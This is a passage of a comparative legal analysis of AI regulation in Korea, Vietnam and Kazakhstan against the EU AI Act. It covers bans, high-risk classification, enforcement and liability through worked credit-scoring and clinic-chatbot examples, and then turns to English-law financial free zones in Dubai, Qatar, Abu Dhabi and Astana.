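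Korea dropped the EU's term "high-risk" but its statute still covers much of what the term refers to in Europe. Kazakhstan uses the same term as the EU, with a different test to define it. Counting the countries with "risk-based" AI laws therefore requires reading the definitions as well as the headings.

### Different bans, and different exceptions

Crum thought other countries might copy the EU's bans more readily than the rest of its law. Kazakhstan's list of seven bans comes closest to the EU's. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) calls it broadly consistent with European regulation. Five of the seven have recognisable counterparts in the AI Act, while the other two forbid AI systems to break data law or to produce content that other laws prohibit. Vietnam adopted less of the EU's list, and Korea's Act bans no type of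 AI system.

| Practice | EU | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Banned | Banned if it is deliberate and systematic, uses faked people or events, and causes serious harm | Banned |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | Banned | Banned; the protected groups include ethnic minorities | Banned |
| Social scoring | Banned if it leads to unrelated or disproportionate disadvantages | No specific ban | Banned unless a law provides otherwise |
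| Emotion recognition | Banned at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons | No specific ban; some uses on pupils are high-risk | Banned without consent, unless a law provides otherwise |
| Inferring race or religion from biometric data | Banned, with narrow exceptions | No specific ban; classifying people by religion for administrative measures is high-risk | Banned if the purpose is discrimination |
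| Predicting crime from a person's profile alone | Banned | No specific ban | No specific ban |

The row on emotion recognition shows how much the conditions matter. A school in the EU is not allowed to use cameras to judge whether pupils are bored. In Vietnam, software that tracks pupils' eyes, faces or emotions is on the high-risk list, so a school can use it once the provider has assessed its own product. Kazakhstan bans emotion recognition unless the person consents, so a school would need the pupil's consent and an employer would need the employee's. Employees may agree readily because they want to keep their jobs. The Kazakh ban also covers shops and streets, which the EU's does not.

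Vietnam's bans mostly concern what people do with AI. They forbid using it for anything already illegal, or for fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order. The law also prohibits disabling human control of a system or removing a mandatory label. The EU has comparable requirements but treats them as ordinary duties rather than prohibitions.

Two of Kazakhstan's bans, on social scoring and emotion recognition, allow exceptions provided for by other laws. Khamidullina and Greshnikov's English version uses the word "legislation", which in Kazakhstan can include ministerial orders, but the Russian text uses *zakonami*, "by laws", so only a statute can create an exception. This is a real but modest safeguard. The EU wrote its exceptions for emotion recognition into the ban itself, so widening them would require amending the AI Act. In Kazakhstan, a law on policing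 or border control could authorise emotion recognition without any debate about the AI law, and statutes that existed in 2025 may already do so.

### One credit model under four laws

Suppose a bank buys a model that uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate how likely she is to default. At first, a loan officer looks at the estimate and decides whether to lend. Later the bank removes the officer from the process, and its software approves or rejects applications without anyone reading them.

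In the EU, the model is high-risk in both cases. Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people, as credit scoring does. From December 2027, the provider will have to meet all the high-risk duties and carry out its own conformity assessment. The bank will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses the model, which most private companies do not have to do. A rejected applicant will be able to ask what part the model played in the decision.

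The loan officer does matter under the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. But her involvement may not be enough to avoid that restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice decided in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems covers credit scoring only if the system makes the final decision, the bank acts on it without independent approval by a credit officer, and the loan reaches a threshold set by the State Bank, the country's central bank. If a credit officer independently approves the loan, the model is low-risk, because a scoring program in the back office does not deceive anyone about whether they are talking to a machine. The bank's main duty is then to explain itself if the authorities see signs of a legal violation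 or an effect on someone's rights.

Without the officer, the class depends on the size of the loan, and the Decision gives no figure. It also leaves the State Bank to define the "high value" transactions in the other banking entry. Providers cannot tell which loans count until the State Bank sets an amount. A threshold in dong suits a central bank that worries about large bad loans, but it suits applicants less well, because someone who needs a small loan to repair a motorbike may be poorer and have nowhere else to go. Unlike the European entry, the Vietnamese one is not limited to individuals, so it could also protect a company that applies for a large loan.

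If the loan is large enough, the provider must notify the ministry, assess the model's conformity or hire a body to do so, and meet the other high-risk duties. A bank that was already using such a model when the Decision took effect has until September 2027 to comply.

In Kazakhstan, the bank would have to consider what would happen if the model failed. While the bank still has loan officers, they could go back to assessing applications by hand, which would be slower and might lose the bank some money, so the model would fit the medium tier. Once the officers are gone, a failure might stop lending altogether. At a large bank, the effect on the economy could be significant enough for the high tier, and the cybersecurity law expressly lists the banking sector as critical infrastructure. The effect would not be significant enough at a small lender, but the AI law gives no figure for separating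 large banks from small lenders.

None of this depends on whether the scores are fair, which other parts of Kazakh law address more directly. The AI law prohibits discrimination in general terms, and Khamidullina and Greshnikov report a new rule in data law that forbids automated processing that alters a person's legal rights unless she explicitly consents. They mention a company that assesses creditworthiness with a consumer chatbot as an example of an owner who might be at fault. Data law also has its own tiers. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), organisations that hold data on at least 500,000 people have counted as large controllers since August and face stricter requirements.

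The EU bans social scoring, which means scoring people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, only if the score leads to disadvantages in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. Kazakhstan left out both conditions, so its ban, taken literally, could cover a credit score based on years of repayments. The bank would then have to rely on the ban's exception for scoring that another law permits. Kazakhstan has had a law on credit bureaus since 2004, which probably meets this requirement. The same exception could also let the state score its citizens.

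Another difficulty for the rejected applicant is that Kazakhstan's AI law gives rights to explanation to the "user", defined as the person who uses the system for a task. In a bank, that seems to mean the loan officer. Another article refers to a user about whom the system makes decisions, so a court could include the applicant, but Vietnam avoids the doubt by defining "affected person" separately. Khamidullina and Greshnikov point to a similar gap in the Kazakh law, which never defines a developer. If the bank bought a flawed model, it could be hard to establish whether the seller or the bank is responsible.

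Korea's statute covers the model most plainly, since loan screening is one of its examples and the clause includes evaluations as well as decisions. An officer's presence should therefore make no difference, but in practice it might, because the science ministry's guidelines consider human involvement in the final decision. When the Act took effect, Minbyun, an association of human-rights lawyers, objected to exemptions of this kind. It also complained that the "users" the Act protects are often hospitals and financial companies rather than their patients and customers. If the bank counts as a user, most of the duties fall on the company that sold it the model. Korea's older credit information law helps the applicant in the second case, because it lets people contest a fully automated credit assessment and ask for an explanation of it.

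| Law | Officer decides | Software decides | Deciding clause | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | High-risk | High-risk | Annex III, point 5(b), and the profiling rule in Article 6(3) | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and conformity assessment by the provider; rights assessment and explanation by the bank |
| Vietnam | Low-risk | High-risk from the State Bank's threshold upwards, otherwise low-risk | Second banking entry in Decision 33 | If high-risk: notification, conformity assessment, risk management, documentation and human oversight. If low-risk: explanations to the authorities in certain cases |
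| Kazakhstan | Probably medium-risk | Medium-risk, or high-risk if a failure would seriously affect the economy | Article 17(1) | Risk management and documentation in every tier; security requirements for state systems if the model is also critical infrastructure |
| Korea | High-impact on the wording, but the guidelines may exclude it | High-impact | Loan screening in Article 2(4) | Advance notice, risk management, explanation, user protection, human supervision and records |

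### What the drafters copied and what they rebuilt

The rules on labelling changed least. In all three countries, companies must tell people when they are dealing with AI and must mark artificial images, sound and video. Vietnam, like the EU, lets artists label a film or artwork in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment, and Korea has a similar rule. Kazakhstan goes further and requires companies to tell users about any goods or services they produce with AI. Europe may not be the only model, because China has required both visible and embedded labels since September 2025.

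Kazakhstan's clause on risk management also closely copies Article 9 of the EU's Act, going step by step from known risks in normal use to foreseeable misuse and then to "appropriate and targeted" measures. The EU requires this process only for high-risk systems, but Kazakhstan requires it of every owner, so the Kazakh tiers make less difference to an owner's duties.

A rule requiring a label or a risk file is easy to copy because a company can comply without a standards body or an outside certifier. Kahn-Freund would have placed such rules near the carburettor end of his scale, among those that transfer easily. To define high risk, a government has to decide which industries and public bodies need closer scrutiny, and each country relied on existing rules or institutions to do this. Kazakhstan used its test for critical infrastructure, and Vietnam relied on ministries that knew their own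 sectors.

Of the four predictions about a borrowed high-risk category, Teubner's fits these texts best. He would expect the category to acquire a new legal function, and it has become a form of computer security in Kazakhstan and largely a check on unsupervised machines in Vietnam. This is only moderate support, since his theory can accommodate many outcomes. The labelling rules and Korea's list of fields, which resembles the EU's, also give Watson's prediction some support.

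Kahn-Freund's prediction fits less well. It was that definitions and lists would arrive almost unchanged, and that resistance would appear later in the regulator's powers and staff. Deference to powerful groups could explain why Vietnam's list omits employers and most police work, and why Kazakhstan reserved exceptions to its bans. But Vietnam applied its strictest procedure mainly to decisions by public authorities about minorities and religion, which is hard to explain as deference to the state.

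Legrand was right that "high-risk" would reflect local ideas of harm, but it did so because the drafters openly rewrote the definition. A proper test of his view requires officials in different countries to interpret nearly identical words. The labelling rules now make such a test possible, for example if regulators in Hanoi and Seoul have to decide whether a lightly retouched photograph needs a label.

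The other half of Teubner's prediction concerns how companies respond. In Vietnam, a bank would most likely keep its automated model and have an employee approve each result. The State Bank could check whether employees really review the results by counting how many loans each one approves in a day and how often they overrule the model.

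## Who applies the borrowed rules

An inspector needs the power to demand a bank's records to find out whether its employees really review its automated loan decisions. Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan each gave the main responsibility for their AI laws to a ministry that also promotes the AI industry, and none of them created an independent AI regulator. Kahn-Freund's theory would predict this, since an independent regulator might overrule ministries and large companies. A simpler explanation is that these ministries already employed the officials who understood AI.

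### Companies classify themselves

In all three countries, the company is the first to classify its system. A Korean company must review before launch whether its product is high-impact. If it is unsure, it can ask the science ministry to decide, as Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains. A company with a high-impact product must publish the main points of its risk plan and the names and contact details of the people who supervise the system. A rejected loan applicant can therefore check whether the lender considers its system high-impact.

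Vietnamese providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of their classification, and the authorities can require them to reclassify a system. Kazakhstan relies much more on owners to classify their own systems. Its AI law gives the AI ministry general powers of control and supervision but has no procedure for confirming an owner's classification.

The Kazakh law provides for an outside check only when the owner of a high-risk system applies to add it to a public list of "trusted" systems, which government agencies compile for their own sectors. The owner must then have the system audited, so owners who suspect that their systems would fail can avoid the audit by not applying. According to EY's *Law on Artificial Intelligence Kazakhstan* (2025), private auditors carry out these audits under rules written in 2018 for information systems in general.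 They also examine the training data and look for banned functions.

Lawyers describe this audit differently. Amangeldy (2026), in *AI Regulation And The Ministry Of Artificial Intelligence In Kazakhstan*, writes that high-risk systems in general are subject to audits. Khamidullina and Greshnikov say that an audit is mandatory for high-risk systems that count as critical infrastructure. The AI law itself requires an audit only from applicants to the trusted lists, although security rules outside that law may require others.

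The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Question | Korea | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies a system? | The company | The provider | The owner or possessor |
| Who checks the classification? | The science ministry, if the company asks or the ministry investigates | The authorities, who can demand a new classification | The AI ministry has general supervisory powers but no set procedure |
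| Who may assess conformity? | Nobody has to; certification is voluntary | The provider or a body it hires for 40 listed systems, an outside body for the other six | Private auditors, for systems that apply for a trusted list |
| Which technical standards exist? | Ministry guidelines | Unclear for AI; the high-risk list assigns each system an assessment route | The 2018 audit rules, with extra checks for AI |
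| What is the maximum fine? | 30 million won | The government sets fines by decree | 432,500 tenge, or 865,000 for a repeat offence within a year |
| Is there a reported case, order or ruling? | None known; the grace period lasts until at least January 2027 | None known; systems already in use have until March or September 2027 | None known |

### Korea's year without fines

Korean companies have had to obey the AI Basic Act since 22 January 2026, but the science ministry has promised not to enforce it in most cases for at least a year. The government confirmed this grace period the day before the Act took effect, as Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. It covers investigations, fines and, according to Shin & Kim, corrective orders. The ministry will still investigate in very exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights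 violations. It also runs a help desk for companies that do not know what the Act requires.

After the grace period, the ministry will be able to fine a company up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for any of three violations: failing to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, disobeying a corrective order, or, for a large foreign company, failing to appoint a representative in Korea. A lender that has no risk plan and nobody supervising its scoring model breaks the law, but the ministry can fine it for this only if it refuses an order to comply.

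Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *South Korea Trends and Developments*, call this approach "minimal enforcement" and report that the ministry prioritizes industrial growth. They contrast it with the EU, where they say a tool needs extensive government evaluation before launch. They overstate the contrast, because most EU providers will assess their own high-risk systems.

There is a good case for starting this way, because few regulators have experience judging whether a lender's AI risk plan is adequate, and early fines would have fallen partly on companies that had misunderstood a new law. The EU has been even more lenient, postponing the high-risk duties themselves, while Korea postponed only their enforcement. A Korean lender already has the duties, so its business partners can require compliance in their contracts, and a judge in a damages case could take a violation into account.

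The Act may also never have much force. The ministry announced a minimum length for the grace period but no end date, and the fines will be small even afterwards. A foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won must appoint a representative, and the maximum fine for a company of that size is 0.003% of revenue. In the EU, breaking the high-risk rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The exception for human rights violations may not help much either, because discrimination by a recruitment program is seldom discovered until somebody investigates.

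The delay looks sensible so far, since the ministry has used the time to publish guidelines and advise companies. The fines are a more lasting weakness, because a company that expects a corrective order before any fine can save money by doing nothing until the order arrives. From 2027, the Act's effect will therefore depend mainly on how often the ministry investigates and issues orders.

### Vietnam's decrees and deadlines

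Vietnam's National Assembly left the government to complete much of the AI law. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, but the Prime Minister's list of high-risk systems did not apply until 15 August, so providers had only the general definition for five and a half months. The State Bank also sets a loan threshold.

Government decrees also impose fines. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam's Decree 330* (2026) describes a decree that sets penalties for violating cybersecurity and data protection rules. A bank whose scoring model misuses customers' data could therefore face a penalty under data law, regardless of the outcome under the AI law.

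Legislating in layers lets the government add a dangerous system to the list without returning to the National Assembly. But a provider can't know its duties until the last decree or threshold appears, and each ministry or agency that has to issue one can delay the rest.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) sets out the deadlines, which depend on the sector and on when a system went into use. Systems running before 15 August 2026 have until 1 September 2027 to comply if they are in healthcare, education or finance, and until 1 March 2027 in other sectors. Any listed system that goes into use in the six months after 15 August must comply by 1 March 2027. A bank that started automated lending in July 2026 has six months longer than one that started in October, presumably because it is easier to build a new system to the rules than to change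 an old one. During the transition, the authorities can still suspend an existing system that poses a serious risk.

The March deadline for systems already in use covers 39 of the 46 entries on the list, including all those in transport. Most of their providers can do their own assessments. Five of the six entries that need an outside certificate also have the March deadline, and the sixth, for surgical robots, has until September.

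It is unclear which organisations, if any, Vietnam has authorised to issue these certificates. The country has certifiers for other products, but a laboratory that tests motorcycle helmets has no obvious way to test whether software wrongly cuts off a family's benefits under an ethnic policy. Such a test needs an agreed limit on errors and sample cases with known correct answers. If no certifier is ready by March, the authorities will have to switch the systems off, tolerate illegal use, or extend the deadline, as the EU did with its own.

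### Small fines and a missing developer

Unlike Korea's AI law, Kazakhstan's has no grace period. The country's code of administrative offences has contained two AI offences since the law took effect. EY describes the first as an owner's failure to tell users about AI-generated results that may mislead them, and the second as a failure to manage the risks of a high-risk system, if this leads to harm such as damage to health or discrimination.

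The fine for a first offence is 64,875 tenge for an individual and 432,500 tenge (about $850) for a large company, according to Ulitin in *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*. Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider such sums insignificant for medium and large businesses and think bad publicity could hurt a bank more than the fine. But a company gets bad publicity only if somebody brings a case against it.

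Neither offence covers simply choosing the wrong risk class. The second applies only to high-risk systems, so an owner who chooses a lower class can also use that classification to argue against a fine, although the ministry or a court could reject it.

Kazakh authorities held 59 people liable for spreading false information online in the first five months of 2026, according to interior ministry figures in Караван's *МВД* (2026). The figure is weak evidence about the AI law, because spreading false information was an offence before that law existed.

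The law distinguishes owners, possessors and users of AI systems. Its chapter on rights and obligations does not mention developers, although Amangeldy writes that the law defines their rights and obligations too. Khamidullina and Greshnikov point out that the law also does not define distributors or integrators (companies that build another firm's model into a product for a customer). It makes everyone involved in creating and operating a system responsible "based on their role", but does not describe the roles of a developer or an integrator.

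Owners must also reconcile the AI law with two other statutes, the data protection law and the Digital Code of July 2026. GRATA International's *Digital Compliance 2026* (2026) finds inconsistencies among the three, beginning with recommendation feeds. GRATA's lawyers think an online shop would be wrong to classify its feed as low-autonomy because the customer decides whether to buy. In their view, the person who makes the final choice must work on the owner's side, and no employee can check a selection that software assembles in milliseconds.

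The AI law applies its bans to any system with a forbidden function, whatever its autonomy. But according to GRATA, shops also assume that a low-autonomy label exempts them from the bans on manipulation and hidden profiling. The false sense of safety this gives them may matter more than the incorrect label itself.

The three statutes also give overlapping rights to people affected by automated decisions:

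- Under the AI law, users can ask for an explanation, but in the manner that the owner's user agreement and other legislation prescribe.
- The data protection law, as changed by the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), lets people object to automated processing of their data, and the company must consider an objection within three working days.
- The Digital Code, in Amangeldy's summary, lets people request a human review and an explanation of the main factors.

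A bank that rejects an objection within three days may have complied with the data protection law and still owe the applicant a human review under the Code. These rules overlap more than they conflict, and guidance from one ministry could resolve the overlap. Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law Amendments in 2026* (2026) notes that the AI ministry is also the data protection authority, so it is well placed to issue that guidance. But it also manages the national AI platform and state data centres, so it would be checking some systems that run on its own infrastructure.

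### A chatbot gives the wrong advice

A private clinic in Almaty wants a chatbot that tells patients how soon they need to see a doctor. A local IT company builds it on a language model rented from an American supplier and adds its own instructions. The chatbot tells a patient that it is an AI. She describes chest pain, and it offers her an appointment in four days. The next day she has a heart attack that leaves her with permanent heart damage.

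The first step is to work out who owns the system. The AI law distinguishes the model from the system built on it. The supplier owns the model, but the clinic or the IT company owns the chatbot, depending on their contract. The clinic runs the chatbot, so the clinic would probably count at least as its possessor and have a duty to manage its risks.

A fine is unlikely, because the clinic did not hide its use of AI and the second offence requires a high-risk system. The clinic had a plausible reason to choose the lowest tier under Kazakhstan's outage test, because patients could telephone reception if the chatbot went offline. The ministry could argue that dangerous advice is a disruption, but even if it won, the fine would go to the state.

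The AI law refers a patient seeking compensation to the Civil Code. Khamidullina and Greshnikov write that the Code has no special rules for harm caused by AI, so courts would probably apply its general rules, which require an unlawful act, fault and a causal link. They consider it virtually impossible to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault for what a complex model did.

A claim against the clinic may have better prospects than that. The Civil Code normally presumes that a person who unlawfully caused harm was at fault unless they prove otherwise. The patient could also point to ordinary mistakes by the clinic, such as using a general-purpose model for medical advice and having no nurse review urgent cases. Since January 2026, consumer law has also required sellers to warn customers about the possible risks of services that use AI. She would find it harder to show that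 she would have recovered if the chatbot had sent her to hospital at once.

If the clinic has to pay, it will try to recover the money from the IT company. The warranties and liability limits in their contract will largely decide the outcome. Without the chatbot's logs, the clinic may be unable to show whether the bad advice came from the IT company's instructions or from the model.

The American supplier is the hardest party to recover damages from. Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect a developer to be liable under general law according to its role. They also propose strict liability for developers for defects in a system's architecture. The patient has no contract with the supplier. The IT company does, but the contract may cap the supplier's liability and send disputes to a foreign court. Damages awarded in Kazakhstan would be hard to collect if the supplier had no assets there.

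If the clinic sent the patient's medical details abroad without valid consent, she would also have a claim under data protection law. Khamidullina and Greshnikov report that courts often hold companies liable for data violations, whereas case law on AI has yet to develop. The outcome of this claim is therefore easier to predict, but the claim concerns her privacy, not the heart attack.

The clinic would therefore probably pay first, and would bear the whole loss if its contract with the IT company was weak. Copying more of the EU's AI Act would have helped only a little, because the Act defines providers and deployers but leaves compensation to other laws. In the EU, these include a revised product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. If the manufacturer is outside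 the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer instead.

Korea has solved a different part of the problem by defining a deployer in its Act as someone who offers products or services using a developer's AI, which would cover the IT company. A large foreign supplier also needs a representative in Korea, but the representative deals with the ministry, not with injured patients.

### Too early, or not working?

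All three countries have completed the first step of taking hold, enactment, although Vietnam still needs some of the details.

In Korea, the second step is also largely complete. The ministry has powers and guidelines, and the Act does not depend on certifiers. The government has deliberately postponed the third step, application in real cases, so the lack of fines before January 2027 is not evidence that the law has failed. It would be a bad sign if the ministry kept extending the grace period without a specific reason. It would be worse if a high-impact system killed someone and the ministry did not investigate, because it reserved that power for such cases.

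Vietnam is part of the way through the second step. It has a ministry in place, but no certifiers are publicly known to be ready. If the government extends the coming March deadline for the five systems that need outside certificates, that would show it set the deadline before it had the means to meet it. A shortage of certifiers could not explain an extension for self-assessed systems as well.

Kazakhstan set up its AI ministry in September 2025, two months before the AI law, so the main body for the second step existed from the start. The absence of reported cases is slightly more informative than in Korea because the law has no grace period, but it is still weak evidence after less than eleven months. Brazil's data protection authority took more than two and a half years to impose its first fine. The lists of trusted systems should provide earlier evidence, because the agencies must publish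 them online. If the lists are still empty in 2028 and the ministry has never overruled an owner's classification, it will be hard to argue that it is still too early to tell.

There is hardly any evidence yet from any of the three countries on the fourth step, changed conduct. Labels on AI-generated images would be the easiest change to observe, but they could be misleading because international companies may be adding them to comply with the EU's labelling duties rather than local rules.

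No one can yet compare these countries with the EU on high-risk systems either, because the EU's duties for listed uses do not start until December 2027. Vietnam's first deadline comes nine months earlier, so European officials may be able to study Vietnamese cases before they have any of their own.

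## How financial free zones import a whole legal system

Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan put foreign ideas into their AI laws and left their own ministries to apply them. Some governments have gone much further in commercial law, importing judges and lawyers along with the rules for four financial free zones: the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), the Qatar Financial Centre (QFC), Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) and the Astana International Financial Centre (AIFC). The zones' law comes largely from England, whereas the surrounding countries have codified civil law, which in the Gulf also draws on Islamic law.

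According to *Transplanting English Law in Special Economic Zones in Asia* (Bantekas, 2022), the founders presumed, without any particular theory of legal transplants in mind, that investors around the world would trust only English law. They had some reason to, since English law already governed many of the Gulf's energy and finance contracts.

### Making room for a second system

The United Arab Emirates is a federation, so Dubai could not exempt a district from federal law on its own. In 2004 the federation amended its constitution to allow financial free zones, and a federal law exempted them from federal civil and commercial law. A federal decree then created the DIFC, a cabinet resolution fixed its boundaries, and a Dubai law set up its regulator and courts. *The Rise of Distinct Common Law Commercial Zones in Islamic Countries* (Yeung and Huang, 2019, conference draft) traces these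 steps. Abu Dhabi relied on the same federal law when it founded ADGM in 2013. Qatar, which is not a federation, created the QFC with a single law in 2005.

Kazakhstan had a harder constitutional problem, because its 1995 constitution prohibited special courts "under any name". A constitutional statute established the AIFC in December 2015 and declared that its court was not part of the country's judicial system. A 2017 constitutional amendment allowed a special legal regime for finance in the capital but did not mention a court. The AIFC Court therefore began work in 2018 with uncertain constitutional status, which later caused trouble.

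National criminal law, including the law on money laundering, still applies in the Gulf zones. In Qatar, however, conduct that complies with QFC rules is not a crime under Qatari law. In Astana, Kazakh law still applies wherever it does not conflict with the zone's own rules.

### Four ways to bring in English law

Dubai mostly wrote its own statutes for its financial free zone, the DIFC, including a contract code, although England has never codified its contract law. A DIFC law of 2004 ranks English law fifth among the sources that apply in the zone, and the judges do not follow it automatically. In 2020 a party to a mortgage dispute argued that the DIFC court should issue a provisional foreclosure order, as English courts do, to allow time for repayment. The judges refused because the zone had modelled its land law on Australia's. A newer provision, Article 8A, lets common law supplement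 the zone's statutes. Akin's *Common Law Meets Common Sense* explains that the drafters left the judges to decide how much common law to apply.

Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), applies English law directly. A 2015 regulation makes English common law part of ADGM's law "as it stands from time to time", and a schedule adds 47 English statutes, beginning with the Statute of Frauds 1677. New English case law therefore enters ADGM's law automatically, but the British Parliament's amendments to those statutes apply only if ADGM adopts them. Countries that copied the French civil code had no such link to later French court decisions.

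ADGM's judges can still depart from English decisions. The House of Lords held that an English court could not summon a director from abroad to answer questions about his company's unpaid debt. In 2020 the ADGM Court interpreted its own version of the rule on such summonses more broadly, so that it could summon a director from elsewhere in the UAE.

Qatar's founding law for the QFC does not mention English law, and the zone's contract rules follow, almost word for word, a set of international principles drawn up by the intergovernmental organisation UNIDROIT. It was the judges who introduced English law. In one case, an insurer argued that part of an insurance broker's claim for referral fees was too old, because each referral was a separate contract with its own time limit. The QFC's rules did not cover how time limits worked for a running account, so the court borrowed an English rule about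 bank accounts. But the court also drew on local law. Bantekas cites a study of 68 judgments from 2009 to 2018 in which the court referred to 114 Qatari sources and 57 English ones.

The AIFC's governor described his zone as a "copy-paste" of the DIFC, according to Long Finance's *My Word Is Our Bond*. The AIFC statute bases the activities of the zone's court on the principles and legislation of England and Wales. By 2022, however, the court had shown little inclination to use English law, and Bantekas considered most of its cases insignificant. In one case, it interpreted a contract under ordinary Kazakh law. Bantekas notes that few of the zone's companies were familiar with the common law.

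| | DIFC | QFC | ADGM | AIFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Dubai, UAE | Qatar | Abu Dhabi, UAE | Kazakhstan |
| Founding law | 2004 | 2005 | 2013 | 2015 |
| Main route for English law | The zone's own codes, with English law as a fallback | The judges | Direct application | The zone's own regulations, with English law as the court's model |
| Main regulations in 2019 | 27 | 29 | 17 | 20 |
| Financial regulator | Dubai Financial Services Authority | QFC Regulatory Authority | Financial Services Regulatory Authority | Astana Financial Services Authority |

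### Judges, regulators and bailiffs

Legrand argued that a rule loses its meaning when lawyers with different training adopt it. The zones largely avoided this by bringing in lawyers with the original training. In May 2026, for example, a panel of the DIFC Court of Appeal consisted of two former Australian chief justices and a retired English appeal judge. English solicitors and barristers also moved to the zones, where, Bantekas remarks, employers pay them well to keep practising the law they already know.

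The host state still controls appointments. Under the Supreme Legislation Committee's *Law No. (2) of 2025 Concerning Dubai International Financial Centre Courts* (2025), the Ruler of Dubai appoints the judges on the recommendation of the DIFC's president, who is also Dubai's first deputy ruler. The Ruler can remove a judge only for incapacity or misconduct, after a disciplinary inquiry. But overseas judges serve fixed terms, and those who want another term depend on the same officials for reappointment.

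Each zone also has its own financial regulator, and some zones provide a way to challenge its decisions. Qatar created a special tribunal for complaints against the QFC's authorities, whose rulings can be appealed to the zone's court. In Dubai, the DIFC Courts can review decisions by the zone's public bodies.

Suppose a bank in the DIFC refuses to pay a software company in mainland Dubai. The case belongs in the DIFC Courts because one party is registered in the zone. The hearing is in English, and the judge applies DIFC contract law unless the parties have chosen another law. If a manager at the bank turns out to have forged an invoice, the judge can refer the forgery to Dubai's attorney general, because the zone has no jurisdiction over crimes.

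If the software company wins and the bank has enough money in the zone, the DIFC's enforcement judge can enforce the judgment directly. If the bank's property is elsewhere in Dubai, the DIFC judge must ask a mainland enforcement judge for help. The judgment must be final and carry a formal order for execution, and the software company must provide an Arabic translation and pay the mainland court's fees. The mainland judge may not re-examine the merits of the case but can report legal reasons that prevent enforcement.

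### Who uses the courts

More than 8,000 active companies are registered in the DIFC, according to Chambers and Partners' *The Last 365 Days in the DIFC Courts*. The DIFC Courts received 1,509 cases in 2025, 43% more than the year before (DIFC Courts, 2026). Two-thirds of them were small claims, worth 84,000 dirhams (about $23,000) on average.

Companies and individuals with no connection to the zone can also agree in writing to use its courts. The DIFC Courts (2026) reported that 243 of their 810 cases in the first half of 2026, or 30%, came this way. The share was 41% after excluding 220 requests to enforce earlier decisions.

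These voluntary users are more local than the zone's international reputation suggests. Dubai Media Office's *DIFC Courts attract parties from UAE, 22 jurisdictions in H1 2026* (2026) shows that 201 of the 243 cases in the first half of 2026 were small claims and 30 were in the main division of the Court of First Instance. In 14 of those 30 (47%), at least one party was from outside the UAE. In the other 16, businesses or people based in the UAE chose the DIFC Courts over the mainland courts.

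The enforcement figures are harder to interpret, because a filing shows only that a creditor asked for enforcement. The DIFC Courts reported 350 enforcement filings in 2024 and 341 in 2025. There were 220 in the first half of 2026, more than double the 106 in the first half of 2025. The amount of money the mainland courts collected on DIFC judgments would be better evidence.

The AIFC's arbitration centre in Astana has handled close to 5,000 cases, about 90% of them with no direct link to the zone, according to Long Finance. That suggests demand for a neutral way to settle disputes. Long Finance is not disinterested, though, because its parent firm, Z/Yen, played a small part in promoting such zones. Arbitration is also private, so the figure is little evidence about the AIFC Court.

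### Separating law from tax, location and money

*The Rise of Distinct "Common Law" Financial Zones in Islamic Countries* (Huang, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) calls the four zones an "excellent natural experiment" on law and development.

The zones are not a good natural experiment, because companies choose whether to come under the new law by registering. The zones also offered them new courts, tax guarantees and ownership rights all at once, which makes the effects of each hard to separate.

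The quality of the mainland courts does not clearly explain the choice either. Yeung and Huang cite the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking for 2019, which put Kazakhstan fourth in the world for enforcing contracts at a time when the country was importing a court for that purpose. But the ranking is weak evidence, because the World Bank abandoned it in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data, including some of the UAE's figures.

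Ownership rules probably mattered a good deal at first, because foreigners could own all of a company in the zones when mainland law restricted them. The DIFC's guarantee of 50 years without tax on profits mattered less than it might seem, since most mainland companies paid no such tax either until the UAE introduced a general corporate tax in 2023. Location and state money are harder to rule out as reasons firms came. The Gulf zones are close to sovereign wealth funds, energy companies and huge construction projects, which would attract banks and law firms under almost any tolerable legal system.

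The cases that parties bring by agreement are the clearest evidence of demand for the courts themselves. A company that opts in gets a hearing in English before a DIFC judge and a judgment that the mainland courts are supposed to enforce. Opting in brings no tax guarantee and requires no office in the zone.

Even so, these companies may not want English law. Agreeing to use the DIFC Courts does not change the law that governs a contract. *From Freezing Orders to Enforcement Appeals* (Martin, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a DIFC judge decided a dispute over the steel façade of Dubai's Museum of the Future under UAE law and awarded one of the companies about 50 million dirhams. Some of the zone's success may therefore come from its judges and procedure rather than from the imported rules.

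### A way around the mainland courts

The arrangement for enforcing judgments across the zone's border let creditors use the DIFC Courts to reach assets in mainland Dubai, which mainland judges had reason to dislike. Suppose a Singapore company wins an arbitration against a trader whose only property is a warehouse in mainland Dubai. Because the mainland courts had a reputation for rejecting awards on technical grounds, the company might go to the DIFC Courts first, although neither party had any connection to the zone. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Dubai Judicial Tribunal* explains that once the DIFC Courts had recognised the award, the mainland courts had to enforce it without reviewing the merits. Lawyers call a court used in this way a conduit jurisdiction.

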